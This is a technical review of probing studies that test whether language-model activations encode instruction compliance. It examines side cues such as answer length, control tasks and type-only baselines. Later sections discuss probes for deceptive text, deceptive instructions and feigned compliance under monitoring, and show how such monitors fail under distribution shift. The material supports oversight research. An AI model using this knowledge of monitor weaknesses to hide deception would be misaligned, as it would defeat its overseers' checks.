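Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) demonstrated the second problem on BERT, an older language model, in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. They used INLP to remove information about grammatical relations between words. This removed 779 directions and cut BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94% to 9%. Removing 779 random directions cut it to 5%, so the drop to 9% was not evidence that BERT's predictions depended on that grammatical information.

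Mean projection does less damage. For each class, it removes only the direction from the average of all other activations to the average of that class. In the same experiment, it needed to remove 41 directions and lowered accuracy to 79%, whereas removing 41 random directions left accuracy at 94%. *Null It Out* needed 35 rounds to remove gender, and *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports comparable protection from a single mean projection. For constraints, indiscriminate damage would have lowered the performance of every other probe, so the small losses on most pairs suggest that it wasn't severe. The few large losses can't be called dependencies without a comparison with random directions.

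Rocchetti and Ferrara call this a causal ablation, but they measure a probe's accuracy, and the model doesn't generate any text with the altered activations. The results therefore concern overlap between probes and don't show whether the model relies on any of the information when it follows an instruction.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) also measured the model's behaviour after the removal. A linear probe on BERT's activations could identify where phrases begin with 85% accuracy, yet removing that information left word-prediction accuracy at 94%. A probe can thus depend on information that the model doesn't need, at least from that layer on.

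Rocchetti and Ferrara also compared the row spaces directly. They pooled test activations from all nine types, projected them onto each type's row space, and measured how strongly each pair of projections correlated. The measure gives more weight to directions that account for more of the variation, and runs from 0 for unrelated information to 1 for identical information. No pair of types scored close to 1.

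The groupings also varied by model. Term inclusion and term exclusion were in the same group in Gemma but in different groups in Llama and Qwen, even though both require the model to match a word in the prompt against the text. Character count had its own group in Llama but shared one with word count and JSON in Gemma and Qwen. Term exclusion and toxicity were grouped together in all three models, perhaps because both involve unwanted words. Because the groupings vary so much, they are better evidence against a universal mechanism than for any particular list of underlying skills. The pool also mixes activations from different layers, which Rocchetti and Ferrara acknowledge may blur the comparison.

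### What a weaker general probe shows

Two simple models show that the gap between 0.82 and 0.72 can arise with or without a shared signal, even though it looks like evidence against one.

A general probe can score well above chance even if the constraint types share no signal. Suppose that nine types have nine unrelated directions, and that a probe trained on each type is right 95% of the time. If the probe scores are normally distributed, complying answers average 1.64 standard deviations above the threshold and failing answers average the same distance below. On any one type, a general probe that adds up all nine directions gets signal from one direction and random noise from all nine. The noise is √9 = 3 times as large, so the distance shrinks to 0.55 standard deviations and accuracy falls to 71%.

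Now suppose all types share a direction along which complying answers lie 0.58 standard deviations above the threshold and failing ones 0.58 below. Each type also has its own direction, along which the distance is 0.71. A probe that uses only the shared direction is right 72% of the time. A specialist probe combines the shared direction with its type's own, which gives a distance of √(0.58² + 0.71²) ≈ 0.92 and an accuracy of 82%. These accuracies match the two figures reported for Llama, so a real shared signal could produce those figures.

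Weak transfer between pairs of types is ambiguous for a similar reason. In the second model, a specialist tested on another type is right only 64% of the time, because more than half its weight is on a direction that is irrelevant there. Averaging the weights of eight specialists raises accuracy on a ninth type to 70%, because their private directions partly cancel out while the shared one doesn't. In the first model, accuracy would be 50%. The two models therefore differ most clearly when a probe trained on many types is tested on a new one, as in Heo and colleagues' test with 23 types. Their near-chance averages are stronger evidence for separate signals than the general probe's deficit, though they come from older language models.

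Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that even failed transfer does not show that signals are separate. They trained probes to separate true from false statements in Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on five basic kinds of truth, such as facts and logical inferences, transferred well to one another but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. Yet a probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one. The researchers conclude that a general direction existed and that the narrower training had failed to find it.

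A jointly trained probe that works on several constraint types doesn't prove that they share a signal either, because a sum of unrelated directions also works on every type it includes. Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all their datasets at once did about as well as one made by adding the separate probes' weights, and slightly worse than the separate probes themselves. They took this as a sign that the directions were nearly independent.

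Ying and colleagues offer a more constructive test, stratified INLP. It first removes directions learned from all domains together, then looks for directions that predict truth in one domain alone. In the same model, they found general directions that worked across domains and specific ones that were accurate in their own domain but fell toward chance in others. The same two steps could be applied to constraints to measure how much of the signal is shared and how much is specific to each kind. In steering experiments, though, the specific directions improved the model's answers, while the general one made them slightly worse. A shared direction could therefore exist for constraints too but have little effect on whether the model complies.

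They also criticize the usual evidence from angles between probes. Azizian and colleagues describe most of their probe directions as nearly at right angles because the cosine similarity is below 0.5. But a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions among 3,584 numbers, the size of the activations they used, would typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Moreover, a probe's weights may be large along directions in which the activations hardly vary, where they have no effect on the scores. Ying and colleagues correct for this with

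cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) √(bᵀΣb)),

where a and b are the two probe directions and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary. Take a = (1, 3) and b = (1, −3), and let the activations have a variance of 100 in the first entry and 0.01 in the second, with no correlation. The ordinary cosine is −0.8, so the probes look almost opposed. The corrected value is 0.998, and the probes do give nearly identical scores. In the truth experiments, the corrected measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, against 56% for the ordinary cosine. Rocchetti and Ferrara's comparison of row spaces largely avoids this problem, because it uses projected activations and takes account of their variance.

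### High accuracy in the first layers

Some of Rocchetti and Ferrara's probes exceed 0.9 accuracy within the first few layers, before the model has done much processing. Whether this reflects compliance depends on how well the swapping of texts worked. In the ideal case, each text appears equally often as a pass and as a failure:

| | Five-word text | 20-word text |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asks for five words | Complies | Fails |
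| Prompt asks for 20 words | Fails | Complies |

Neither the prompt nor the text alone determines the label here, because compliance depends on whether they match. A linear probe that adds a contribution from the prompt to a contribution from the text can get at most three of the four cases right, or 75%. To do better, it needs activations in which the model has already compared the two. Early layers can perform some comparisons, such as detecting that a word occurred before, so high accuracy there is possible. But it would be much easier to reach if the complying and failing texts differed in a way the probe could detect without the prompt.

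Term exclusion probably has this problem. A text that obeys "avoid the word cat" nearly always obeys "avoid the word dog" too, so a plain swap would label many complying texts as failures. If Rocchetti and Ferrara counted only texts that contain the banned word as failures, every failing text would contain a word from their list, such as "smoker" or "recipe", while most complying texts would lack the rarer listed words. A probe could then score well by detecting any listed word, whichever one the prompt bans. Term inclusion is safer, because a text containing "smoker" can pass for one prompt and fail for another.

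The JSON data raise a different doubt. The requests for JSON differ only in subject, so the swap, as described, pairs a request for JSON about an animal with valid JSON about a vehicle, which the parser would accept. A probe trained on such pairs learns to detect the wrong subject, so its accuracy is little evidence of whether the model detects invalid JSON.

One could check for such differences by training the same probes on the texts with the prompts removed. If accuracy stays above 0.9, the probes don't need information about what the prompt demanded. The result would also affect the case for separate signals, because accidental differences are usually specific to one constraint type. They would raise the specialists' scores without helping the general probe, and they wouldn't transfer to other types. Heo and colleagues' forecasting probes don't have this problem.

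## The view that probes read side cues instead of compliance

Sceptics hold that probes mostly detect side cues, which are properties that go along with compliance in a dataset without being compliance. Accidental differences between complying and failing texts are one source of these cues. The texts tend to differ in length, quality, topic and style, and a probe will use whichever difference is easiest to read from the activations. On this view, the forecasts of Heo and colleagues work on new tasks but fail on new constraint types because the cues carry over only to new tasks.

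### How a side cue takes over a probe

Logistic regression lowers the penalty on its training examples by any means available, and nothing in the penalty distinguishes compliance from length. Suppose an activation has two independent, normally distributed entries. One tracks the answer's length, and the averages of complying and failing answers lie 1.2 standard deviations apart on it. The other carries a fainter trace of compliance itself, with averages 0.6 standard deviations apart. The best linear probe weights the entries in proportion to these gaps, so length gets twice the weight of compliance. Here is how that probe does on new data:

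| Relation between length and compliance in the new data | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.83 |
| None | 0.58 |
| Reversed | 0.28 |

A probe that used only the compliance entry would score 0.66 in all three cases. Training does not produce this probe because the mixture does better on the training data.

Length is a plausible side cue. *How Much is Left?* (2026) reports that a single linear layer can predict from a model's activations how many tokens the model has yet to write, which at the start of an answer is the answer's whole length. *LARFT* concludes from its measurements of Qwen2.5-7B that planning a length before writing requires deep layers, while shallow layers already encode the length of the text so far. Both forecasting probes and checking probes could therefore pick up length.

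Answer length would be a useful side cue in Heo and colleagues' data, because the tasks range from a haiku to a smartwatch manual and a longer answer has more chances to use a forbidden word. If each token had a 0.5% chance of completing a forbidden word, a 20-token haiku would comply 90% of the time and a 400-token manual 13% of the time. A forecasting probe could exploit this on tasks it had never seen by detecting that the prompt calls for a short answer. For required words, the relation would be reversed, since a longer answer is more likely to include them. A probe that had learned one relation would then do badly on the other. The constraint type could also be a side cue.

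*How Much is Left?* also cites Yonatan Belinkov's 2022 review of probing, which cautions that a probe's accuracy shows what it can decode from the activations, not what the model uses. The sceptics question even what the probe decodes, because a probe trained on the label "complies" may have learned to detect short responses.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a test for a related problem, a probe that succeeds through its own capacity to memorize. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with its part of speech. They then built a control task, in which every distinct word gets one random label and keeps it wherever it appears:

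| | the | dog | chased | the | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real label | determiner | noun | verb | determiner | noun |
| Control label | verb | adverb | noun | verb | pronoun |

The control labels follow no grammar, so a probe can get them right in a new sentence only by recognizing each word and recalling its arbitrary label. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

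A linear probe was right on 97.2% of the real labels and 71.2% of the control labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network had almost the same accuracy on the real labels, 97.3%, but it also learned 92.8% of the control labels, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The network's high accuracy on the real labels is therefore much weaker evidence that ELMo had sorted words by part of speech.

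Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second layer than on the first (31.4 points versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes each word's identity easier to read, which helps a probe memorize. Small differences between layers in constraint studies could have a similar cause.

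*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticizes the selectivity measure. It tested a method that gets labels from the language model through a prompt instead of a separate classifier. The method learned 74% of the control labels, only about 20 points below its accuracy on the real task. It therefore looked worse than the classifiers by selectivity, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this conflict to an assumption behind control tasks, that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe and not from the representations.

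A constraint probe can be highly selective without detecting compliance. The control task's random labels have nothing to do with length, so a probe that reads only length would do well on the real task, do badly on the control task, and score as highly selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity to mean that a probe succeeds because the activations encode the target property.

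Researchers can test whether a probe relies on a side cue by building a control around that cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when researchers patch it into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which measures how well a probe can recover position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but removes any other link between the states and their labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so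 they were detecting more than position. Shuffling compliance labels among answers of similar length would test for a length cue in the same way.

### Truth probes, negation and unfamiliar data

The sceptics' best-known example comes from research on truth. Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on a language model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann later showed that such probes fail in basic ways, for example on negated statements, as Bajwa and Poesio (2026) recount in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*.

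A probe trained on statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" could classify them all correctly by detecting only whether the city and the country belong together. It would then misclassify both "Paris is not in France" and "Paris is not in Japan". Testing it on more statements like the original ones would not reveal the problem, because the cue and the truth agree in all of them. For this reason, Bajwa and Poesio base their conclusions on data from outside the training distribution.

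Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data show that a probe can score well by reading a side cue even when researchers take precautions. The probe has to separate replies that endorse a user's false claim from candid replies. To catch probes that had learned to detect only agreement, they included candid replies that agree with a user who is right, which make up 29% of the candid class. A probe that detected only agreement would score these the same as the sycophantic replies, but it would correctly separate the other 71%. Its AUROC would be 0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855, which is at least as high as that of many published probes.

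Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found the same fragility in probes for deceptive text, along with a partial remedy. The probes, tested on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, have AUROCs above 0.96 on clean benchmarks but fail when the test data differ from the training data. After training on texts in varied styles, they averaged AUROCs of 0.979 to 0.983 on unseen styles in both the 4-billion and the 27-billion model. Kumar concludes that the earlier probes failed because their training data were too narrow, not because the models lack the signal. Similarly, the toy probe above gave most of its weight to length although a usable trace of compliance was present. Kumar's results are good evidence that a probe can rely on side cues, but they also show that broader training can find a signal that narrower training missed, as in Ying and colleagues' work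 on truth.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes also struggle on long inputs and multi-turn conversations, which it notes are hard for language models too. Heo and colleagues' constraint prompts are short and contain a single request, whereas a real user may state a constraint once and expect the model to follow it ten messages later.

### Length and quality in IFEval answers

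The most direct evidence about constraints comes from the second Apple study, on whether models can estimate their own uncertainty about following instructions. Heo and colleagues examined the same four models' answers to the original IFEval prompts and found that failing answers were longer on average for every model. The table gives the difference in tokens for each category of constraint; positive numbers mean failing answers were longer.

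| Category | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-2-13B | Mistral-7B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation (no commas) | +196 | +208 | +90 | +269 |
| Set opening or ending | +105 | +117 | +73 | +20 |
| Upper or lower case | +128 | +6 | +94 | +32 |
| Length limits | +72 | +40 | +37 | +93 |
| Required content, such as placeholders | +131 | +99 | +28 | −11 |
| Keywords | +24 | −2 | −32 | −11 |
| Format, such as JSON | +26 | −7 | −17 | −9 |
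| Language of the answer | +32 | +68 | −36 | −9 |
| All categories | +57 | +12 | +7 | +47 |

Heo and colleagues stress that the direction of the length difference between failing and passing answers varies between constraint types. It also varies between models within a type. Failing answers to language constraints were longer in both LLaMA models and shorter in the other two. Many of the differences are also small. In Mistral, the overall gap is 7 tokens, while the standard deviation of the lengths is more than 175.

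Length matters most for the instruction to avoid commas. LLaMA-2-7B's complying answers averaged 49 tokens and its failing answers 246. If lengths were normally distributed, which is only roughly true here, length alone would give an AUROC of about 0.86 for this category, against 0.59 for all categories together. But length seems to be more than a side cue in this case, because a short answer has fewer places for a comma, so brevity probably helps the model comply.

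The quality of the answer creates a second confound. An answer can obey a ban on naming planets by being vague ("Objects in space around a star"), and a fuller answer can break the ban by mentioning Earth and Mars. Heo and colleagues asked LLaMA-2-7B to score answers from 0 to 9, took the score as its stated confidence that the answer complied, and had GPT-4 rate how well each answer performed the task. The average confidence was:

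| | High task quality | Low task quality |
|---|---|---|
| Answer complies | 7.53 | 7.00 |
| Answer fails | 7.42 | 6.64 |

Moving from low to high quality raises the model's stated confidence by 0.53 or 0.78, while moving from failure to compliance raises it by only 0.11 or 0.36. Confidence was higher for high-quality answers that failed than for low-quality answers that complied. This is partly due to the prompt, which asked for an overall score that reflects "better overall performance", so rewarding quality was consistent with the instructions. The table also covers only stated confidence, so the claim that a probe would confuse quality with compliance in the same way is an inference.

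### Controlled-Easy, Controlled-Hard and Realistic

To separate these influences, Heo and colleagues built sets of answers and gave the same sets to all four models. They kept only answers that GPT-4 rated above 8 out of 9 for task quality.

For the Controlled version, GPT-4 wrote answers that comply with the constraint, clear violations and near misses, with instructions to keep their lengths similar. One prompt asks for a refinery operator's resume that includes the words "friends" and "Hanson". The complying answer has both words, the clear violation has neither, and the near miss has "Hanson" but uses "colleagues" instead of "friends". Controlled-Easy compares the 429 complying answers with 411 clear violations, and Controlled-Hard compares them with 381 near misses.

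The Realistic set contains 369 complying and 345 failing answers that five language models produced naturally, with no control for length. Averaged over the categories, failing answers are 308 tokens long and complying ones 235. In the Controlled version, the averages are 236 for clearly wrong answers and 216 for complying ones, so the balancing removed most of the gap.

Heo and colleagues compared a linear probe with several other scores. Perplexity measures how unexpected the model finds the text per token. For t tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₜ, it is

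perplexity = exp(−(1/t) · Σ log pᵢ).

Sequence probability is the product of the same probabilities, so it falls as the text gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a text of 10 tokens has a sequence probability of about one in a thousand and a text of 20 tokens about one in a million, but the perplexity is 2 for both. Another score, normalized p(true), asks the model whether the answer followed the instructions and compares the probabilities it gives to the two replies. These are the ranges of AUROC across the four models, with the probe at the middle layer:

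| Score | Controlled-Easy | Controlled-Hard | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.72 to 0.79 | 0.51 to 0.58 | 0.61 to 0.72 |
| Stated confidence | 0.64 to 0.71 | 0.52 to 0.56 | 0.48 to 0.53 |
| Normalized p(true) | 0.54 to 0.72 | 0.51 to 0.62 | 0.51 to 0.56 |
| Perplexity | 0.58 to 0.62 | 0.53 to 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.52 |
| Sequence probability | 0.42 to 0.48 | 0.47 to 0.52 | 0.61 to 0.63 |

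Sequence probability behaves as the sceptics would predict for a side cue. It does better than chance on natural answers, where failures are longer, but loses this advantage when the lengths are similar. On the Realistic set it also comes close to the probe, beating it by 0.01 on LLaMA-2-7B and trailing it by 0.03 on both Mistral and the larger LLaMA, and by 0.09 on Phi-3-mini.

The probe's averages on the Realistic set are also less reliable than they look, because they give all eight categories equal weight. Phi-3-mini has the highest average, 0.72, which includes a perfect 1.00 for the language category, a category with 12 answers before the split into training and test data. The probe scores 0.52 on format and 0.49 on keywords, the two largest categories. Weighting the categories by their number of answers lowers the average to 0.60.

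The Controlled-Easy results are harder for the sceptics to explain. The probe does better there than on natural answers, although length gives it little help and GPT-4 wrote both the complying and the failing texts. Something other than length therefore separates these answers. The probe also beats stated confidence on all four models, which Heo and colleagues take as a sign that the activations contain more than the model can express. But that comparison favours the probe, because only the probe learns from labelled answers and because stated confidence comes from a question about overall performance.

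On Controlled-Hard the probe drops nearly to chance. Perplexity beats it on both LLaMA models, normalized p(true) beats it on Phi-3-mini, and on Mistral the probe only ties for first place. One explanation is that the probe detects how well an answer matches the prompt as a whole. An answer that omits both keywords matches less well than one that uses them, while an answer with only one is hard to tell from an answer with both. A weak but real compliance signal would produce a similar decline, because near misses are harder for any detector. The result rules out a strong version of the claim that these models register compliance, since checking for the word "friends" is trivial for a program. It also makes it less likely that the probe relies on a stylistic trace GPT-4 left whenever it wrote a wrong answer on purpose, because the probe should have detected that trace in the subtly wrong answers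 too.

### Twenty reworded prompts

Sceptics have another argument in the first study by Heo and colleagues, where the probe direction aligned more closely with changes in a prompt's wording than with changes in the task or the constraint's difficulty.

The experiment is too small to show whether the probe detects compliance or only wording. Each prompt's five rewrites are averaged, so the sample size is 20, not 100. That is enough to detect a large, consistent difference. If rewording had the higher cosine similarity in 15 of the 20 prompts, a sign test would give p = 0.04, while 14 would give p = 0.12. But 20 prompts are too few to link the shifts to outcomes, because at these models' base rates for forbidden words, they would comply on only about four to six of them.

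Cosine similarity also leaves out how far a change moves the activation. If Δ is the shift from the original prompt to the average of its rewrites, and θ is the angle between Δ and the probe direction w, then the probe's score changes by

w·Δ = |w| |Δ| cos θ.

A shift of length 10 with a cosine of 0.1 changes the score by 1.0 times |w|, while a shift of length 2 with a cosine of 0.3 changes it by 0.6 times |w|. Replacing the whole task may well move the activation further than rewording does, so it could change the score more despite its lower cosine.

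The rewrites weren't always neutral either. GPT-4 wrote them and, in a second pass, confirmed that the meaning was unchanged. But in the published example, a request to include "coding, Python, computer, experience" becomes "four words coding, Python, computer, or experience", and the "or" makes the request ambiguous. Because GPT-4 wrote all the rewrites, their average may also contain a trace of its style, and the cosine would reflect any overlap between that style and the probe direction.

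### When a side cue is good enough

Someone who wants warnings may not care why a probe works. If a business uses one model for one kind of request and always forbids commas, a probe that detects only how long the answer will be can still be useful. Its warnings will be right more often than chance as long as short answers remain more likely to comply. A side cue can even be the better choice if it is easier to detect than compliance and just as stable.

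The weakness of side cues is that they can fail when the model or the users' requests change. For constraints on the language of the answer, the rule "shorter answers comply" would have an AUROC of 0.58 on LLaMA-2-7B's answers and 0.37 on Mistral's, under the same rough assumption that lengths are normally distributed. A business that switched from LLaMA-2-7B to Mistral would therefore get warnings that were worse than random. The rule could also fail on the same model if users began to add "in under 50 words" to their requests, because nearly all the answers would then be short and length would barely separate compliant answers from non-compliant ones.

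## Does the probe know more than which constraint was requested?

In a dataset that mixes constraints, the constraint type is itself a side cue, and probably the easiest one to detect at the end of the prompt. In Heo and colleagues' data, LLaMA-2-7B-chat complies with 79% of required-words prompts and 19% of forbidden-words prompts. A predictor that used only the constraint type would give every prompt of the first type a score of 0.79 and every prompt of the second a score of 0.19. It would do far better than chance, but it couldn't distinguish a resume that will include a forbidden word from one that won't. A probe has to beat this type-only baseline before its score counts as evidence about individual prompts.

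### The AUROC of a type-only baseline

Heo and colleagues don't report this baseline, so the figures below are calculated from their table of success rates. The calculation assumes that each reported AUROC comes from one test set that pools all five constraint types. The paper's description suggests this, since Heo and colleagues trained one probe on all five types and give one score for each model, layer and token. If they had instead calculated an AUROC for each type and averaged the five, the type-only baseline would score 0.5 and their results would be much stronger evidence.

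The success rates for LLaMA-2-7B-chat correspond to 290 complying and 220 failing answers, or 290 × 220 = 63,800 pairs. The baseline gives every answer of one type the same score, so a complying answer scores higher than all failing answers from harder types and ties with those of its own type. A higher score counts as a win and a tie as half a win. For example, each of the 24 complying answers with a fixed ending scores higher than 83 failing answers with forbidden words and ties with 78 failing answers of its own type, for a total of 83 + 78/2 = 122 wins.

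| Constraint type, hardest first | Complying | Failing | Pairs won by each complying answer | Pairs won in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden words | 19 | 83 | 41.5 | 788.5 |
| Fixed ending | 24 | 78 | 83 + 39 = 122 | 2,928 |
| Placeholders | 78 | 24 | 161 + 12 = 173 | 13,494 |
| Required words | 81 | 21 | 185 + 10.5 = 195.5 | 15,835.5 |
| Word frequency | 88 | 14 | 206 + 7 = 213 | 18,744 |
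| All types | 290 | 220 | | 51,790 |

The AUROC is 51,790 / 63,800 = 0.81. The same calculation for the other models gives these results, next to the best forecasting probes, which were those at the early layer:

| Model | Type-only baseline | Forecasting probe |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-chat | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-chat | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.91 | 0.88 |

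The baseline scores 0.02 to 0.05 higher than the probes for all four models. These gaps are about as large as the variation between Heo and colleagues' random seeds, so they don't show that the probes are worse. The baseline also has an advantage because it uses success rates from every task, while Heo and colleagues trained each probe on 70% of the tasks. This advantage is small because the baseline's AUROC depends only on how it ranks the constraint types. Swapping placeholders and required words, the two types with the closest success rates, would lower the result for LLaMA-2-7B-chat by less than 0.01.

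Even a probe that could only separate the two hard types (forbidden words and fixed endings) from the three easy ones would have an AUROC of 0.79 on LLaMA-2-7B-chat's answers, which is higher than the 0.77 that Heo and colleagues report.

The models also rank in the same order in both columns, with Mistral lowest and Phi-3-mini highest. This would be expected if the probes mainly detect the constraint type, because the type is most informative for models whose success rates differ most between types. But four models are too few to settle this, and two unrelated rankings of four would match about one time in 24.

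### What a pooled score can hide

The probes may still contain information about the individual prompt. A probe could detect nothing about the type but rank answers within each type with an AUROC of 0.77. Its pooled AUROC would also be 0.77 if its scores for complying answers had the same distribution in every type, and so did its scores for failing answers. A probe that detected only the type, with some noise, and couldn't rank answers within a type could reach the same pooled AUROC.

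The pooled AUROC distinguishes these cases poorly because most of its pairs compare answers to different types of constraint. In LLaMA-2-7B-chat's data, only 8,254 of the 63,800 pairs (13%) contain two answers to the same type of constraint. If the type-only baseline ranked answers perfectly within each type but kept its ordering of the types, its AUROC would rise only from 0.81 to 0.88.

If the probe detects only the constraint type, that would explain several other results from the same study. A probe that has learned success rates for four types has no rate for a fifth, so its AUROC should be close to 0.5 on a test set made up entirely of that fifth type. Heo and colleagues found averages of 0.50 to 0.56. But transfer would also be near chance if each type had its own compliance signal, so this test can't distinguish the two explanations. Scoring a probe within each type it was trained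 on would distinguish them, because a probe that detects only the type would fall to 0.5, while one with a real signal for that type would score higher.

If the probe detects only the constraint type, that could also explain why it scores similarly at the end of the prompt and the end of the answer, since the type is the same at both points. The plots made without labels don't rule this out, because passes and failures would also separate if each of the three keyword types formed its own cluster, one with mostly failures and two with mostly passes.

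Other experiments partly avoid the problem. Ashok and May trained a separate probe for each format, so differences in type can't raise the probes' accuracy, but that accuracy is hard to interpret without base rates. The clearest evidence that some probes detect more than the type comes from the Controlled-Easy answers in Heo and colleagues' second study. Every constraint there had roughly as many complying answers as clear violations, so the type was almost useless for predicting compliance, yet the probes still reached 0.72 to 0.79. However, those probes checked complete answers, so the result doesn't carry over to probes that forecast compliance.

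### Five banned ingredients

A recent study of forecasting probes, Arin Agarwal's *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, reports a baseline of the right kind. Agarwal fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. In one version of the training, the model imitated recipes in which a program had replaced the banned ingredients, for instance butter with olive oil. In another, it was rewarded for each of the five it left out. Both raised the share of dishes with none of the five from 4% to about 90%. Unlike a constraint that a user states in the prompt, the ban is never mentioned in the prompts, so the model has to learn it from training. The five ingredients can still be treated like constraint types, because the model leaves some of them out far more often than others.

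Agarwal trained probes on the last token of the prompt for 900 dishes and tested them on 100 others, which deliberately included cuisines that were rare in the training data, such as Filipino and Polish. Each probe had five outputs, one per ingredient, which predicted whether the model's recipe would omit that ingredient. The labels came from a string search.

Across all dishes and ingredients, the recipes omitted the ingredient in 65% of cases. Always predicting "omitted" is therefore right 65% of the time, and every probe in the study did better than that. But the omission rate varied by ingredient, from 19% for garlic to 94% for heavy cream. A predictor given only these rates can choose the more common outcome for each ingredient, which is right 81% of the time for garlic, 73% for butter, 94% for heavy cream, 72% for soy sauce and 67% for sugar, an average of 77.4%. That average is the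 baseline for the probe accuracies in the table, which covers four of the model's 32 layers.

| Probe | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 77.4% | 79.4% | 81.6% | 68.4% |
| Small neural network | 77.4% | 82.6% | 83.8% | 78.4% |

At layer 8, both probes match the base-rate predictor exactly on all five ingredients. They learned how often the model omits each ingredient but nothing about the dish. The best probe, the neural network at layer 24, beats the pooled baseline by 18.8 points but the per-ingredient baseline by only 6.4, so about two-thirds of its apparent success comes from identifying which ingredient the question is about. The remaining 6.4 points are 32 extra correct predictions out of 500, in a single training run.

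These 32 predictions come almost entirely from soy sauce (14 more than the baseline) and sugar (16 more). Agarwal points out that a recipe may lack soy sauce because training suppressed it or because the dish never called for it, as with a Scandinavian salmon dish. A probe that detects the cuisine could predict that soy sauce is missing from the salmon dish without detecting any trace of the ban. Soy sauce and sugar are also the ingredients whose relevance varies most between dishes, so a cuisine detector would have an advantage on them.

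The base rates also support this explanation. A model that omits all five ingredients from about 90% of dishes must omit garlic from at least that many, yet only 19% of the recipes used for the probe results omit it. The labels therefore seem to come from a model that wasn't following the ban, such as the one before fine-tuning. If so, the probes' extra accuracy can hardly reflect the trained constraint.

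One could separate the two causes of omission by testing only on dishes that normally contain the ingredient. Agarwal decided against this because there is no objective list of what belongs in a dish, and proposed code generation as a better setting. If the constraint is to avoid an outdated library function, the specification shows whether the program would need that function, and a parser can detect whether the model used it. Forbidden words in IFEval-simple fall between the two settings. A ban on "resume" constrains a model that is writing a resume, but a response would satisfy a ban on an unlikely word even if the model ignored the instruction.

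The model's own reports predicted the recipe more accurately than any probe did. When Agarwal asked the model which ingredients it would personally use, its reply predicted the recipe with 87.8% accuracy, 10.4 points above the per-ingredient baseline. The same confusion between suppressed and irrelevant ingredients affects this figure, but it affects the probes equally, so the comparison still suggests that a linear probe on one token missed information the model could use when writing a reply.

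### Detecting an instruction and detecting compliance

A type-only explanation requires that a linear probe can detect the type of instruction from the activations, and there is good evidence that it can. In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) gave Mistral and Llama chat models the same questions with and without a sentence telling the model to think step by step and show its reasoning. They took activations at the last token of the prompt and looked for a flat boundary that completely separated the two kinds of prompt. Although the two versions differed by only 15 tokens, accuracy rose to 100% through the layers, faster than when the classifier separated scientific abstracts by subject.

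Saglam and colleagues present this as evidence about instruction following, but the label indicates only whether the sentence was in the prompt. A prompt with the instruction gets the same label whether the model reasons step by step or ignores the request, so training doesn't teach the classifier to distinguish the two. If a 15-token instruction is this easy to detect, a probe should also easily distinguish "do not use these words" from "end with this sentence".

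Research on deception often uses labels of this kind. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a probe trained on pairs of prompts that tell a model to be honest or dishonest. The researchers feed the same factual statement through the model after each prompt and train the probe to detect which prompt was used. They leave out the last five tokens so that the probe can't just detect whether the statement turns out to be true. The probe is meant to capture the model's intention, but the model doesn't choose the statement, and in the training data an intention to deceive always coincides with an instruction to deceive.

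*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tests whether a probe trained to detect a deceptive instruction at the end of the prompt can also predict whether the model will comply and give a false answer. All the prompts in this test contained a deceptive instruction. With a random split, which allowed the same episodes and wordings in both training and test sets, the scores ranged from 0.721 to 0.840. When the test episodes and wordings were kept out of training, the scores ranged from 0.365 to 0.705, a range that includes chance. The probe's apparent ability to predict compliance therefore depended heavily on episodes and wordings it had seen in training. Even detecting the instruction was unreliable when the wording was new. Probes trained on four wordings scored from 0.404 to 1.000 on a fifth, depending on the wording and the layer.

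Testing a probe on answers that lack the target behaviour can expose the same problem. In *PRISM* (2026), a probe meant to detect feigned compliance under monitoring also separated monitored from unmonitored refusals, even though refusals involve no feigned compliance.

A probe that measures how strongly a model represents an instruction could still predict compliance to some degree, even within one constraint type, if that representation is weaker on prompts where the model later fails. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) notes that a model unable to do a task may represent the instruction differently from a capable model, or not at all. It therefore first measured whether each model gave answers of the requested kind, accepting wrong answers if their form was valid.

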